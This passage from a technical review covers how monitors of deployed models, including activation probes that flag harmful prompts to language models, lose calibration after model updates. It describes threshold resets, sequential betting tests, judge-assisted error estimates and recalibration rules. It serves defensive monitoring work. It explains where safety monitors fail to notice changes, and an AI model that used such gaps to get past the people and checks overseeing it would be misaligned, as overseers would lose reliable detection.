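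A different design makes the probe itself less sensitive to such rotations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation vector u with its angles to a fixed set of example prompts, or anchors. For an anchor whose activation is v, the angle is

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

If an update rotated all activations together, these angles would not change. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new model and recomputes the angles. Bakker and Louizos found that probes using these angles kept their AUROC better than standard probes after model updates. According to Shire and Kim's summary, standard probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points under LoRA. But AUROC is again the main measure, so an operator would still need to check the false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

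### A shift and a stretch

If most of the damage comes from scores moving together, two numbers should describe it, namely the mean and standard deviation of the scores of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim test this with what they call the two-moment model:

1. Score a set of harmless prompts on the old model, and compute the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
2. Score the same prompts on the new model, and compute μ₁ and σ₁.
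3. Replace each old score x with μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀. This gives the old scores the new mean and spread but keeps the shape of their distribution.
4. Count the share of these adjusted scores that reach the old threshold, and divide it by the share of old scores that did. The result is a modelled value of r.
5. Compare it with the real one.

The invented monitor from the earlier example gives harmless prompts a mean score of 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and its 1% threshold is 61.6. If an update raises the mean to 53 and the standard deviation to 6, a prompt reaches the threshold when its old score was at least 57.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, 7.5% of harmless prompts now reach the threshold, so the modelled r is 7.5. The higher mean alone gave 4.2% in the earlier example, and the wider spread adds the rest.

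Shire and Kim registered three predictions about this model before any second-phase test scores existed, and all three held. They applied it to the nine second-phase updates at several layers, which gave 63 cells. The modelled r was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual r in 90.5% of cells, compared with 73.0% for a version that adjusts only the mean.

The 90.5% is less impressive because most of the cells were easy to predict. In 41 of the 63, the false-positive rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so a model that always predicted no change would have scored 65%. In the other 22 cells, which are a harder test, the two-moment model was within the margin 77.3% of the time and the mean-only version 40.9%.

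The model cannot forecast how an update will change the false-positive rate, because it calculates the rate for a set of prompts from those prompts' scores after the update. Anyone with those scores could count how many reach the threshold. The model is useful for showing what kind of change occurred. When updates mostly shift and stretch the distribution of harmless prompts' scores without altering its shape, a new threshold can restore the rate.

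Whether refitting the threshold also restores detection depends on the scores of harmful examples, which the model does not include. Shire and Kim cite an experiment on constructed scores (Varshney, 2026) in which refitting recovered most of the accuracy lost when all scores shifted, but less than half of what was lost when the signal weakened.

### Which checks notice the damage

An operator who has kept the harmless calibration prompts can run them through the new model without needing any new labels. Shire and Kim compare several ways of using the resulting scores. Their own, the estimated-rate check, treats the scores as a bell curve. With T for the old threshold and Φ as defined earlier,

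G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check raises an alarm when G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The real change in the false-positive rate was measured on harmless prompts that the check had not used, so fitting its own data could not make the check look more accurate.

The alternatives include counting how many stored prompts reach the threshold before and after the update, and running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test between the old and new scores. An "AUROC rule", built from Duan's criteria, raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. This rule also requires the labelled harmful prompts from before the update. The comparison covers every second layer of the models in the first phase, which gives 156 cells. About 103 of these were damaged and 53 were not.

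| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule raised an alarm in only two cells. It is a sound test of whether the probe still ranks prompts well, but it misses almost all of this damage. Similarity between the two models' activations is also a poor guide to the damage. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a standard similarity index that equals 1 for identical geometry was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet false positives more than tripled.

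The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite fault. It missed very little damage, but it raised an alarm in about 24 of the 53 undamaged cells. These are benign-shift alarms in the terms used earlier, with harm defined as a doubling or halving of the false-positive rate. Sampling noise did not cause them, because the test compared the same prompts on both models. An update that changed nothing would have produced two identical sets of scores and a gap of zero.

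The test responds to a gap anywhere in the distribution, including the middle, far from a 1% threshold. With 1,000 scores on each side and a 5% significance level, it detects a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve and keep their spread, a 1% false-positive rate doubles only at a shift of 0.27 standard deviations. An update that shifts the scores by an amount between these two sets off the test without counting as damage. With more stored prompts, the test would detect smaller shifts, so this range would be wider.

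How much this matters depends on how often updates do damage. In the first phase about two-thirds of cells were damaged, so 80% of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms and 95% of the estimated-rate alarms were correct. If only one update in ten did damage and the checks kept the same error rates, those shares would fall to 19% and 50%. Before acting on an alarm, however, the operator can count false positives on fresh harmless prompts, which takes little effort.

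Shire and Kim registered a prediction that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would clear fewer undamaged cells than their own check, and it did. They registered no prediction for the estimated-rate figures and gave no confidence intervals for them, and neighbouring layers of one model are not independent tests. The averages also hide uneven results. For the Qwen2.5 update, the check caught only about one of the three damaged layers.

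### Repairs that need no new labels

The simplest repair is to score the stored harmless prompts on the new model and set the threshold again. Over the nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Using fresh harmless prompts from the same source worked about as well, with rates of 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. Shire and Kim note that Berlin (2026) already follows a similar routine for a security detector, refitting the relation between scores and false-positive rates at each release.

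Those averages don't show how much the false-positive rate varies from one calibration set to another. Shire and Kim calculate that when a threshold is set on 1,000 harmless prompts for a 1% target, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. An operator who resets the threshold once could therefore get a true rate anywhere between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%.

Resetting the threshold also removes the extra detection. After the Mistral base update, detection on Aegis prompts rose from 39.6% to 79.1% with the old threshold but fell to 35.1% with the new one. The updated model's scores separated harmful prompts from the most suspicious harmless ones slightly less well than before. The other updates in the first phase left detection close to its earlier level or above it.

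Other repairs use live traffic, so the operator doesn't need to keep a calibration set. One of these, quantile transfer, moves the threshold so that it flags the same share of live prompts as before the update, such as the top 14 of every 1,000. When 1% of traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the false-positive rate ended at 0.98 to 1.09 times its target.

The method fails when the share of harmful prompts changes. Suppose ten of the 1,000 prompts were harmful before the update, and the probe flagged four of them and ten harmless ones, for a total of 14. If 50 of the next 1,000 prompts are harmful, the method still flags only 14, so detection cannot exceed 28%. When Shire and Kim raised the harmful share from 1% to 5%, detection on the Aegis updates was between 20.5% and 22.9%. At a 25% share, it was at most 5.0%.

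Restandardisation keeps the threshold and recomputes the means mᵢ and standard deviations dᵢ in the probe's formula from the new model's activations. When these were recomputed on the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, false positives were 1.01 to 1.71 times their target. When they were recomputed on live traffic that was 1% harmful, false positives were 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on Aegis and more than 21 times on WildGuardMix. Using live traffic was worse than no repair in eight of nine cells. The old means came from a half-harmful set, so a typical harmless prompt scored well below that set's average. Live traffic is mostly harmless, so subtracting its means moves a typical harmless prompt's score close to the average, and the prompt looks more harmful than it did before.

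Duan's preferred repair is realignment. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fits a map that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. Of the 216 cells in Duan's repair test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them, either recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. Recovery was almost complete for the personal-information probe. In a separate test, retraining the probes on labelled activations from the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updates had mostly preserved the information the probes need.

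Shire and Kim judged two versions of realignment by the false-positive rate, using nine cells from each phase and their nine LoRA runs. A general linear map left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. A map restricted to rotations and reflections left it that far off in six of the nine first-phase cells, four of the nine second-phase cells and three of the nine LoRA runs. AUROC met Duan's criteria throughout, as it had without any repair. An operator who realigns the activations therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and probably reset the threshold.

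A reset also depends on the stored prompts. Harmful prompts in the reference set raise the new threshold and lower detection. *The Base Case* also found that resetting on harmless prompts from a different population left the rate off target, so a reset on old prompts corrects for the new model but not for a change in users' requests.

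## Tests designed to alarm only when errors rise

An operator can test the model's error rate itself instead of a statistic of its inputs or activations. Several tests do this, and they differ mainly in how many live answers the operator must check, or label. Some need a label for every answer, some combine a few labels with a model's guesses, and others use no live labels.

### Two bounds on the error rate

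Podkopaev and Ramdas compare a bound from before deployment with one that changes during it. The operator first labels a sample of answers and calculates an upper bound U on the model's original error rate. Once the model is live, the operator labels answers as they arrive and keeps updating a lower bound L on the average error rate since monitoring began. With ε for the increase the operator will tolerate, the test raises an alarm when

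L > U + ε

Suppose an assistant got 65 of 1,000 labelled answers wrong before launch, an error rate of 6.5%. In one simulation with 1,000 labels, Podkopaev and Ramdas needed an allowance of about 2.5 points for sampling error. Adding the same allowance here makes U 9%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm sounds only if there is evidence that the live error rate is above 14%.

One of their methods for calculating L works like a series of bets. The operator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the live error rate is above 14%. Each labelled answer multiplies the capital by

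1 + λ(z − 0.14)

where z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and λ sets the size of the stake. With λ = 1, a wrong answer multiplies the capital by 1.86 and a right one by 0.86. If the error rate is exactly 14%, the average multiplier is 0.14 × 1.86 + 0.86 × 0.86 = 1, so the bet is fair. L passes 14% when the capital reaches 40. Six wrong answers in a row would be enough.

A bettor's capital in a fair game is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. Ville's inequality states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c. A bettor who could reach 40 more than 2.5% of the time could stop there and average more than 1, which a fair game rules out. The limit covers the whole run, however often the operator looks, a guarantee statisticians call "anytime-valid". U also has a 2.5% chance of being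 too low, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

An ordinary confidence bound does not guarantee its error rate when it is checked repeatedly. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a bound that was allowed to be wrong 10% of the time. Its error rate stayed within 10% when they checked it once, but soon exceeded that when they recalculated it as data arrived.

The test raises an alarm sooner when the live error rate is further above 14%. Each figure in the table is the logarithm of 40 divided by the average growth in the logarithm of the capital, assuming the best fixed stake for that error rate. An operator doesn't know that stake and has to adjust the stake based on earlier answers, so the alarm takes somewhat longer.

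| Live error rate | Approximate labels before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 11% | Usually no alarm |
| 13% | Usually no alarm |
| 16% | 2,300 |
| 20% | 270 |
| 30% | 44 |

The assistant's error rate rose to 11% when its traffic moved towards technical questions, a benign shift under a five-point tolerance. An increase to 13% would exceed the tolerance, but the test couldn't confirm it because the original error rate might have been as high as 9%. A larger sample before launch would reduce this uncertainty.

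The guarantee requires a loss with a known maximum and independent labelled answers that represent live traffic. The labels can arrive late or in batches. The betting method also assumes that the live error rate is constant. For a changing rate, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.

That average can hide a recent rise in errors. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions with a 6.5% error rate and its error rate then jumps to 25%, the average passes 14% only after about 6,800 more answers. An operator can avoid this by starting a new test at every answer and acting on the first alarm. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ answers before a false alarm, where δ is each test's false-alarm limit. With δ at 5%, that is only 20 answers, so this design needs a much smaller δ. To guarantee an average of 100,000 answers, the capital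 has to reach 100,000 instead of 40, which takes about three times as many labels.

On real images, the test separated harmful changes from benign ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it blurred, shifted and scribbled-over versions, with a 10% tolerance. Only shifting the digit within the frame consistently raised an alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest change. For photographs with added fog, the loss was whether a set of candidate labels omitted the right one, and the tolerance was five points. Fog was consistently harmful only at its most severe level.

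### Betting on ranks instead of errors

A conformal test martingale also accumulates capital from bets, but it bets on ranks. Each labelled example gets a score, such as the size of the model's error. Its p-value is the share of scores in the comparison set that are larger, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no betting strategy can expect a profit. If new errors are unusually large, the p-values cluster near 0, and a strategy that bets on low values gains capital.

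These martingales rank new data against earlier data, so whether they detect a shift depends on how much normal data came before it. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested them on the label shift described earlier, which doubled the error rate. When the shift came before the first observation, the martingales did not detect it, because all the observations were equally abnormal. When 100 normal observations came first, the martingales still missed the shift in many of the 50 runs. The capital can also rise after a shift and then fall as the new data become part of the comparison set.

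Conversely, benign shifts can trigger unnecessary alarms. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a hospital whose patients become younger. Sepsis is easier to predict in younger patients, so the shift does no harm, but a standard martingale can still raise an alarm.

Suppose young patients make up 20% of a large calibration set, and the model's errors on them are all smaller than its errors on older patients. Then the share of young patients rises to 60%. Their p-values all lie between 0.8 and 1, so 60% of p-values now fall in that range. One of the betting rules that Prinster and colleagues use multiplies the capital by 0.5 + p. The capital would reach 20, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, after about 21 patients, even though the model's average error had fallen.

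WATCH corrects the ranks for the new mix of patients. With vᵢ for the calibration scores and v for the new score, and ignoring ties, the weighted p-value is

p = Σᵢ wᵢ · [1 if vᵢ > v, otherwise 0]

The weights wᵢ are the same q(x)/p(x) ratios that let an operator reuse old labels under covariate shift, scaled to add up to 1. In the example, before scaling, each young patient has a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each older patient a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Young patients now make up 60% of the total weight, so their p-values fall between 0.4 and 1, while older patients' p-values fall between 0 and 0.4. Together, the p-values are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the bets stop making a profit.

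The system runs two martingales:

1. A standard martingale that uses only the inputs looks for covariate shift, and starts the reweighting when it finds some.
2. A weighted martingale that uses the labels raises the alarm if the p-values are still uneven after reweighting.

If both respond, Prinster and colleagues attribute the alarm to a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. If only the weighted martingale responds, they attribute it to concept drift. They simulated three cases and averaged 20 random runs of each. The weighted martingale raised no alarm for a mild shift towards younger patients. It did raise an alarm when patients were much older than those in the training data, and when the relation between age and risk changed, as it might if a new microbe were especially severe in children. The averages show the typical response but not how often a single run goes wrong.

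The false-alarm limit depends on correct weights, which the operator has to estimate in practice. The theory also requires a condition called bag sufficiency, which earlier versions of the paper omitted. Prinster and colleagues say the correction does not affect their experiments.

Even with correct weights, an alarm from WATCH does not establish harm. An assistant's first Swahili questions could cause an alarm even if it answered them well, because there are no old Swahili questions to reweight. High p-values can also add to the evidence for an alarm, so WATCH could raise one when the correct answers change in a way that makes the model's errors smaller.

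### When better forecasts also cause an alarm

Farran's *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) introduces PITMonitor, which monitors whether a model's predicted uncertainty still matches actual outcomes. It is for models that predict a distribution of outcomes. PITMonitor computes the probability integral transform, the probability the model assigned to a result no higher than the actual one. If a model forecasts a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the outcome is 110, the transform is 0.84. For a well-calibrated model, the transforms spread evenly between 0 and 1.

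PITMonitor ranks each transform among the earlier ones and bets on the ranks. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, and the return on a new rank is the number of bins times the share of earlier ranks in the same bin (with a small starting count added to each bin). With ten bins, a bin holding 20% of earlier ranks would return 2, and one holding 5% would return 0.5. Because the date of a change is unknown, the monitor starts a new bet at every observation and weights the bet starting at observation t by 1/(t(t + 1)). These weights add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies, and an alarm threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

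But under the guarantee, an alarm is false only if the distribution of transforms has not changed. PITMonitor should not alarm on a model that was badly calibrated from the start and remains equally bad, but it can alarm on one that improves. For example, an overconfident model's transforms collect near 0 and 1 because outcomes often fall outside its narrow forecasts. If the outcomes become less variable and start to fit those forecasts, the transforms spread out evenly. PITMonitor treats this improvement in calibration like any other change, so an operator would have to check whether calibration improved or worsened before recalibrating.

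Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial streams for each of three kinds of change, with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. The monitor's detection rates were competitive with the best of seven standard drift detectors, which Farran ran at their default settings. It took much longer to detect changes that affected only part of the input range.

The design contributes to such delays. A bet started at observation 2,500 has so little weight that it would have to grow about 125-million-fold to cause an alarm by itself, although earlier bets can contribute. New transforms also join the comparison set, so the ranks become evenly distributed again, and a weak signal may disappear before the capital reaches the threshold.

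### A few human labels and many from a model

Labelling every answer is too expensive for most language-model services. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps the comparison of L with U + ε but estimates the error rate from a small labelled sample and a larger unlabelled one. A second model, the judge, supplies its own labels for both. The estimate is

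R = η · J(unlabelled) + H(labelled) − η · J(labelled)

J is the error rate according to the judge, H is the error rate according to the true labels, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose η = 1 and the judge finds errors in 10% of 1,500 unlabelled answers. On 100 labelled answers, the judge finds errors in 9% and people find them in 14%. The judge's rate is five points too low on the labelled answers, so the estimate is 10 + 14 − 9 = 15%.

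The estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, because the judge's bias appears in both J terms and cancels. This holds only if the labelled answers are a random sample of the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. The correction would be wrong if, for example, the labels came only from users who complained.

A poor judge can still make the estimate noisier. In most of the paper's experiments, each time step supplied one labelled example and 15 unlabelled ones. If people and the judge each find errors in 20% of answers, the variance of an estimate from the label alone is 0.16. By the paper's formula, at η = 1, a judge whose verdicts correlate at 0.8 with the true ones lowers the variance to 0.075, but a judge with a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.235. The best η for the weaker judge would give 0.147. The method can therefore choose η, using only data from before the current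 step because choosing it after seeing the current labels could bias the estimate.

The language-model experiment used Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, to answer questions from benchmarks in medicine, common sense and general knowledge. From step 200, the questions included harder ones that a larger model had also failed. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The test using only the labels raised an alarm at about step 530. The table gives the average alarm step with different judges.

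| Judge | η fixed at 1 | η chosen from earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the best judge, the delay after step 280 fell from about 250 steps to 170. The weakest judge barely shortened the delay at η = 1. The gains are modest partly because the combined estimate can range from −η to 1 + η instead of from 0 to 1, so the lower bound has to allow for more extreme values.

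In a separate run without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step. That target is loose, and the other experiments used an even looser default of 25%, with 20 percentage points allotted to the live bound. In the paper's approximate formula, the delay is proportional to log(1/δ), where δ is the limit for the live bound, so reducing δ from 20% to 1% would make the delay nearly three times as long.

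An image experiment in the same paper also included a test that used no live labels. Gradually increasing noise pushed the error rate past the tolerated level at step 600. The test that used only labels raised an alarm at about step 800, and the combined test raised one at about step 760. The label-free test had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment.

### Predicting errors without live labels

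Amoukou and colleagues replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's errors. Because this second model explained less than 30% of the variation in true errors in their tests on tabular data, they use it only to separate inputs with large errors from the rest, which is easier than predicting the size of each error.

The method uses labelled data from before deployment to set two cut-offs, one above which a true error counts as large and one above which a predicted error flags the input. It tries a grid of pairs, keeps those where fewer than 20% of flagged inputs have small errors, and picks the pair that catches the largest share of large errors. On the tabular data, the chosen pairs caught between 40% and 90% of large errors. The rates were similar after the data shifted, and the share of flagged inputs with small errors was almost always below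 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%.

After deployment, the test needs only the share of inputs that the second model flags. Suppose that before deployment this model correctly flagged 8% of all inputs as having large errors, wrongly flagged 2%, and missed another 4% that had large errors. In total, it flagged 10% of inputs, and 12% had large errors. It now flags 20%. If wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of inputs, at least 18% of live inputs have large errors. Amoukou and colleagues' first test compares this 18% with the original 12%. Their second test compares it with the 8% that were correctly flagged before deployment, so it raises an alarm sooner. Both tests also allow for sampling error.

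They compared the second test with a simpler one that averages the predicted errors. They ran both tests first on artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, then on US census data, where a model trained on one state's 2014 data predicted incomes in other states and years.

| Data and test | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts, share of flagged inputs | 83% | 11% |
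| Artificial shifts, average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census, share of flagged inputs | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census, average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

In the census data, the shift began at observation 3,300, and the test detected it on average at observation 3,727, a delay of about 430 observations. The test still missed half of the harmful shifts. Because the tolerance was zero, any increase in error counted as harmful. The stricter first test raised even fewer false alarms, but it detected far fewer shifts and none in the Californian house-price data.

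The condition on wrong flags held in only about half of the cases. In the rest, wrong flags usually rose by less than one percentage point of all inputs. An operator could allow for an increase that small by setting a tolerance above it, but nobody can measure the increase without labels.

Amoukou and colleagues note that any number correlated with error could replace the second model's predictions. For a language model, that might be an energy score. The condition would then be that high-energy inputs that the model answers well do not become more common. This condition could fail if users began writing in a new language that the assistant handles well.

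### Training classifiers to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a test for harmful shift that doesn't predict errors. It checks whether the training data determine the right answers on the new inputs. If another classifier can match the deployed model on the training data but give different answers on the new data, the training data aren't enough to show which classifier is right.

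The test takes a small batch of unlabelled new inputs and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier of the same type as the deployed model to be correct on the training data and to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs.
2. Remove the inputs on which it disagrees, and train another on the remaining ones, up to five in all.
3. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one classifier disagreed.
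4. Repeat the procedure 100 times on batches of the same size from the old distribution, and raise an alarm if the new share exceeds the 95th percentile of the old shares.

The fourth step is necessary because some disagreement is possible even on familiar inputs. To keep the classifiers accurate on the old data, Ginsberg and colleagues give each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs. With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them has a total weight of 50/51, less than the weight of getting one more training example right. A variant of the test compares how uncertain the combined classifiers are on old and new inputs.

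The test detects shifts from very few inputs. The table gives the variant's detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate and, in brackets, the highest rate among seven earlier methods.

| Data | 10 new inputs | 50 new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, newly collected | 35% (33%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 97% (42%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 45% (15%) | 100% (98%) |

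The deployed models lost substantial accuracy in all three cases, so the results show that Detectron finds harmful shifts. How often it raises an alarm for benign shifts is not clear from these results, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to batches from the old distribution.

Amoukou and colleagues describe a benign shift that would mislead a test based on disagreement between classifiers. In their example, the deployed model perfectly separates two groups of points with a line, and new points lie further to the right but still on the correct sides. A second line can agree with the first on the old points but divide the new ones differently, because the old data don't determine how the new points should be classified. The two classifiers then disagree even though the deployed model makes no errors.

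They also ran Detectron on health-survey data, with no shift in the first 1,300 observations. It raised 1,126 false alarms in 1,700 trials with batches of 100, and 1,493 with batches of 1,000. The procedure should produce a rate near 5% when the old and new batches come from one distribution, so something in this comparison probably differed from the conditions of the calibration. Amoukou and colleagues do not explain the excess, and their own method was the competitor. With larger batches that included shifted data, the results were:

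| New inputs | Shifts detected, Detectron | False among its alarms | Shifts detected, predicted errors | False among its alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 40% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% | 63% | 2% |
| 8,593 | 98% | 60% | 74% | 4% |

Detectron would suit an operator who can investigate many alarms. It has to train new classifiers for every batch, and its guarantee covers a single test, so daily use would need a correction for repeated checks. It can miss a harmful shift when the deployed model is too simple for the task, since classifiers of the same type may be unable to disagree with it where it fails. Because Detectron uses only inputs, it cannot detect concept drift.

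### What a loss means for open-ended text

Of these tests, only prediction-powered monitoring has results on language models, and they come from benchmarks with an answer key. The others were evaluated on images, tabular data or synthetic data. There is no answer key for the summaries or advice an assistant writes, so an operator has to give each reply an error score before testing whether the average has risen.

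Podkopaev and Ramdas require only that the loss assigned to each reply has a fixed range. A grader could mark each reply acceptable or unacceptable, or score it from 0 to 1 against a list of requirements. The operator could also give serious mistakes more weight, which affects the choice of tolerance. Suppose a dangerous reply has a loss of 1 and an ordinary mistake has a loss of 0.1. If 0.5% of replies are dangerous and 6% contain ordinary mistakes, the average loss is 0.011. If dangerous replies triple to 1.5%, the average loss rises to 0.021. With a tolerance of 0.05, that increase would count as benign. Podkopaev and Ramdas also provide a relative version, which raises an alarm when L > (1 + ε)U. With ε = 0.5, the same increase would count as harmful, but confirming it would take many labels because dangerous replies are rare.

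Graders also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of good replies and 5% of bad ones, a true error rate of 6.5% appears as 10.9%, and a true increase of five points appears as 4.5 points. A constant rate of mistakes mostly makes the test less sensitive. Changing graders during monitoring is worse, because a stricter grader raises the measured error rate just as a worse model would. The statistical guarantee covers only the loss as graded.

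An automated grader can mark every reply, but Tehabsim and colleagues found that its marks can differ greatly from a person's. Prediction-powered monitoring can correct for the grader's errors, as long as people keep marking a random sample of replies by the standard the operator cares about.

The label-free tests are harder to transfer. Detectron relies on disagreement between models, so it needs a fixed list of possible answers. Without one, two replies can differ in wording and both be right. A model that predicts errors could learn from graded replies, but it would learn which prompts caused errors before deployment, so it would still miss a later change in the correct answers.

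## Rules that trigger recalibration, and what happens when they fire

An operator can recalibrate a monitor on a fixed schedule, recalibrate early when a drift statistic crosses a limit, or act only when drift coincides with a measured loss of reliability. The numbers in the versions of these rules below are illustrative, although 300 harmless prompts is close to the minimum for certifying a 1% false-positive rate.

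On a schedule:

```
every 30 days:
    gather recent prompts that reviewers confirmed as harmless
    if there are at least 300: set a new band from them
    otherwise: keep the band and ask a person to review
```

Early, after drift:

```
every day:
    if the drift statistic is within its limit:
        follow the 30-day schedule
    else if the last reset was under 7 days ago:
        keep the band and ask a person to review
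    else if there are 300 confirmed harmless prompts from after the change:
        set a new band from them
    otherwise:
        keep gathering, and ask a person to review after 14 days
```

Only with a loss of reliability:

```
every day, if the drift statistic is over its limit:
    grade 500 random answers and find 300 harmless prompts
    if the model's error rate is above tolerance:
        keep the band and ask a person to repair the model
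    else if the monitor flags too many or too few harmless prompts:
        if the last reset was under 7 days ago: ask a person to review
        otherwise: set a new band from those prompts
    otherwise: keep the band
```

The waiting time prevents repeated resets while traffic is still changing. If a monitor needs two resets within a week, the first one probably did not address the cause.

The reliability rule checks the model and the monitor separately because they need different repairs. If the model is making more errors, a new band would stop the alarms without reducing the errors. The rule calls for grading answers only when the drift statistic exceeds its limit, so it misses concept drift that leaves the statistic within that limit. An operator can cover that gap by grading a small random sample of answers every week.

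Most evidence on when to recalibrate comes from medicine and credit, where "recalibration" means correcting a model's predicted probabilities. If 15% of patients with a predicted 10% risk of death die, a hospital adjusts the predictions upwards. This procedure uses true outcomes, whereas an operator can refit the range a monitor treats as normal without knowing whether any of the language model's answers were right. The studies are therefore more useful for deciding how often to recalibrate than for judging the risk that recalibration will hide a failure.

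### When a schedule is enough

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), describing a monitoring system its researchers built, called predefined schedules inefficient and sometimes detrimental. A simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* shows one way they can do harm. When the event rate stayed constant, updated models ended up further from ideal calibration than a model left alone, probably because the updates added sampling noise without correcting anything. Each reset of a monitor's threshold carries the same risk. But when the event rate rose or fell in the simulation, the untouched model's calibration got steadily worse.

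*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* gives more support to recalibrating on a schedule. In the study, frequent recalibration outperformed the other strategies, and its results depended least on the update interval and the amount of past data used. The study also tried applying updates only when a statistical test supported them. This skipped 12 of 24 updates when the test used only the newest quarter's data, and 16 of 24 when it used either two or four quarters. An operator can therefore check often without changing the band each time.

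### A rule that combines drift with measured reliability

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) tested such a rule on 1,347,681 loans issued between 2007 and 2018, a fifth of which ended in default. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict default from ten facts, such as income and credit score. Then they simulated a review at the end of each year from 2010 to 2018.

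The rule compares each year's loans with those of recent years. For numerical columns it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap. For categories such as the purpose of the loan, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of shares and is zero when they match. The drift score is

D = 0.5 · (average Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap) + 0.5 · (average Jensen–Shannon divergence)

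Thresholds of about 0.03 and 0.05 divide the score into low, moderate and severe drift. The rule also checks two signals of reliability, ranking and calibration. It treats ranking as poor if the AUROC is 0.566 or lower, and calibration as poor if the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, is at least 0.094.

| Drift | Reliability | Action |
|---|---|---|
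| Low | Any | None |
| Moderate | Poor calibration | Recalibrate |
| Moderate | Acceptable calibration | None |
| Severe | Poor ranking or poor calibration | Retrain and recalibrate |
| Severe | Both acceptable | Retrain |

The last row leads to retraining a model that is working acceptably, although Rahman and Tabassum say that these signals prevent unnecessary updates after benign changes. The first row has the opposite fault, because a measured failure has no effect when the inputs have hardly changed. Poor ranking also has no effect when drift is moderate.

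They set the cost of recalibration at 1 unit and of retraining at 5, and compared the rule with three simpler policies. Their measure of volatility is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error:

V = average over years of (|Aₜ − Aₜ₋₁| + |Cₜ − Cₜ₋₁|)

| Policy | Cost | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
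| Recalibrate every year | 9 | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year | 45 | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Drift and reliability rule | 12 | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

The rule achieved 62% of yearly retraining's gain in AUROC at 73% lower cost. It triggered one retraining and two recalibrations, which come to 7 units at the stated prices. The total of 12 probably includes training the first model, which the no-update policy was not charged for.

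Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error but had the highest volatility. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each refit followed short-term noise, but their volatility measure counts improvements as well as declines. When they counted only declines, yearly recalibration did slightly better than the trigger rule, at 0.014 against 0.017.

The rule's lower volatility is only weak evidence in its favor, because its limits were chosen using the same nine years on which the results were reported. It was picked from 23 versions for its low volatility within a budget. A version with one fewer recalibration had higher volatility, 0.035, but a lower calibration error, 0.026. The extra recalibration therefore made the model's reliability steadier but its probabilities less accurate on average.

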